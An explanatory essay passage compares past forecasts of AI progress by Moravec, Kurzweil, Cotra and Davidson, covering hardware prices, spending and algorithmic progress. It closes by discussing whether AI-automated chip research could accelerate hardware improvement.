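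Moravec's hardware forecast was quite good. Grace (2015) found that prices were close to his extrapolation. By a conversion she used, his 100 million MIPS is about 4.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. In 2023 an H100 cost $30,000 and had a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. That is 3.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000, or about three-quarters of his target, though this counts only the chip, and an accelerator is less flexible than the computers he had in mind. Moravec had lost some confidence by 2009, when he put the date 20 to 30 years away. AI Impacts suggests that he thought price declines had slowed.

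The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar forecast in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), but he estimated that the brain does 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, about 460 times Moravec's figure. He believed that computing per dollar was doubling every year and that the doubling would speed up, so $1,000 would buy this much computing by about 2023. Per $1,000, the H100 fell short by a factor of about 600. If computing per dollar grows 30% a year, closing that gap would take another 24 years. The two men predicted similar dates from very different estimates of the brain's speed, so a correct date would have been weak evidence for either method.

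Even where the hardware arrived on time, it wasn't enough to produce modern AI. A machine with Moravec's 4.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s would need more than 350,000 years to train Grok 4. He expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful, but one of those would still take over 350 years.

Developers closed this gap by spending more. Moravec had concluded that AI research would have to wait for cheaper machines, asking why anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one human when millions of inexpensive humans were available. Companies instead bought systems that cost billions of dollars, because they could sell a trained model to millions of customers at once.

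GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and Grok 4, from 2025, took about 1,700 times as much. Hardware that improves 40% a year contributes only a factor of 5.4 over five years. The remaining factor of about 300 came mostly from larger budgets and longer runs, along with smaller number formats and better utilisation. If cheaper hardware had been the only source of growth, a run the size of Grok 4's would not have been possible until about 2042.

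### When researchers took the savings instead

Moravec also describes a period when computing became cheaper but AI researchers didn't get more of it. Computers became about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS throughout. In the 1960s, a machine with that much power cost a few million dollars. Laboratories got it from a $100,000 Vax early in the 1980s, then from a $10,000 workstation, and in 1990 from a $1,000 personal computer. Funding was tight and the number of research groups was growing, so researchers bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones.

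Until 1990, budgets per project fell as fast as hardware improved. If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year, a budget that shrinks 29% a year cancels the gain, and the wait becomes infinite unless methods improve. After 1990, the computing power available to each program doubled roughly every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Moravec credits this growth for the improvement in speech recognition, text recognition and robot driving.

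Researchers also developed better methods over those years, so computing power doesn't explain all of the progress. But computer chess fits Moravec's explanation, because sponsors kept providing it with the fastest machines, and it improved even while the computing power available to most AI research stayed flat. Anyone who expects cheaper hardware to end a stall is assuming that budgets would hold steady, and in Moravec's account they didn't.

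### Cotra's biological anchors and Davidson's model

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, using spending and research methods as well as the price of hardware. Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system, using several comparisons with biology. Some are based on the human brain, while the most demanding uses all the computation in the brains of all animals over evolutionary history, about 10⁴⁵ FLOP. She then projected how much compute developers could afford and how quickly better methods would lower the requirement. The forecast date is when developers can afford the compute required.

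She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, so a dollar would buy about 1.3 times as much computing each year as the year before. Epoch AI notes that she expected the price to level off once computing was a million times cheaper than in 2020. At her assumed rate, that would happen around 2070, well after her median date for transformative AI, which was in the early 2050s.

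*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares these assumptions with Epoch AI's later data, using a 2025 review by John Crox. Cotra's assumptions imply that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but the data show 10.7-fold growth. She was roughly right about spending and chip prices, but she expected methods to improve about 30% a year, and they improved about threefold a year. This was the largest error, accounting for about three-quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest arose because she assumed training runs wouldn't get longer.

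Cotra's main source for progress in methods was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress, with a halving about every two and a half years according to a commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad goal. Even a 16-month halving time would have given only a 1.7-fold improvement a year. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

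The blogger Nostalgebraist made another criticism, that the model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue. This looks wrong for the years since 2020, because hardware improving 40% a year makes up only 14% of the 10.7-fold growth, again on a logarithmic scale. The criticism applies better to what the model implies for a stall, since cheaper hardware would make up a much larger share of progress once budgets stopped growing.

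In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her forecast for transformative AI earlier, to a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her main reasons, which didn't include cheaper chips, were that she now thought a less capable system would be enough, that developers might train it on shorter tasks, and that AI had progressed surprisingly fast.

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model starts from similar assumptions about prices and spending but has AI take over part of the research, including chip research. That change moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into the model, the date moved to 2030.

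| Forecast | Assumed price decline | Predicted date | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Halving every 12–18 months | Brain-equivalent computer for $1,000 in the 2020s | Hardware close to his target, but training needed far larger systems |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Halving every year or faster | The same by about 2023 | Hardware about 600 times short of his target in 2023 |
| Cotra, 2020 | Halving every 2.5 years | Transformative AI in the early 2050s | Prices roughly as expected, methods much faster |
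| Davidson, 2023 | Similar at first, faster with AI research | 2043 | As for Cotra |

It is too early to judge the last two dates, and the corrected date of 2030 is only as reliable as the model that produced it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra for using single values for how quickly prices halve and methods improve, instead of ranges that could change over time. Using ranges might have shown how much her answer depended on the pace of improvement in methods.

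### Could AI shorten the wait by designing better chips?

Davidson and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI does the research and design work now done by people at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. Better chips make AI more capable or let developers run more copies of it, and that AI then designs still better chips. The extra copies add to research even if no individual model improves during a stall.

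Whether this accelerates depends on how much harder chip research gets as chips improve. Davidson and colleagues estimate that each doubling of hardware research has brought about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. The earlier estimate from transistor density implies almost the same figure. In that calculation,

growth of price-performance is proportional to research effort ÷ P^b

where P is price-performance relative to today and b is 0.19. Doubling research then brings 1 ÷ 0.19, or 5.3, doublings of P in the long run.

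Suppose AI already does all the research work and has a fixed budget for computing. When P doubles, the same budget runs twice as many copies. If research effort rises with the number of copies raised to the power α, then

growth of price-performance is proportional to P^(α − b)

so progress accelerates whenever α is greater than 0.19. As an illustration, take an α of 0.5, which means that four times as many copies do only twice as much research because they also need equipment. Starting from 1.4-fold a year, a tenfold improvement in price-performance then takes 4.9 years, compared with 8.6 if research effort stays constant.

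Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 65% chance that the chip loop alone could sustain accelerating progress, and about a 75% chance that chips and AI software together could. These figures leave out regulation and conflict. They call the numbers very rough, and in their companion note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, they express limited confidence in its methods. They estimate that chips can improve about a hundredfold within the current approach, and perhaps a millionfold as they near the minimum energy that ordinary computation needs.

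The loop requires AI that can do most of this research, and a stall might begin before AI is good enough. Davidson and colleagues expect chip research to be harder to automate than software research because the tasks are more varied, specialists pass on much of the knowledge without writing it down, and researchers often need a physical experiment to test an idea. In one of their scenarios, however, AI improves its own software about a thousandfold before it runs out of easy gains. Such a stall would leave developers with very capable AI for chip research, so cheaper hardware would have a much better chance of restarting progress.

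Factories would still limit how soon anyone benefited from better hardware. Unlike a new chip layout, a better chip-printing machine has to be built, delivered and installed in the production line before it can be used, and advances in basic materials can take even longer. AI might eventually shorten all of these steps, but until then most of the wait would be for equipment.
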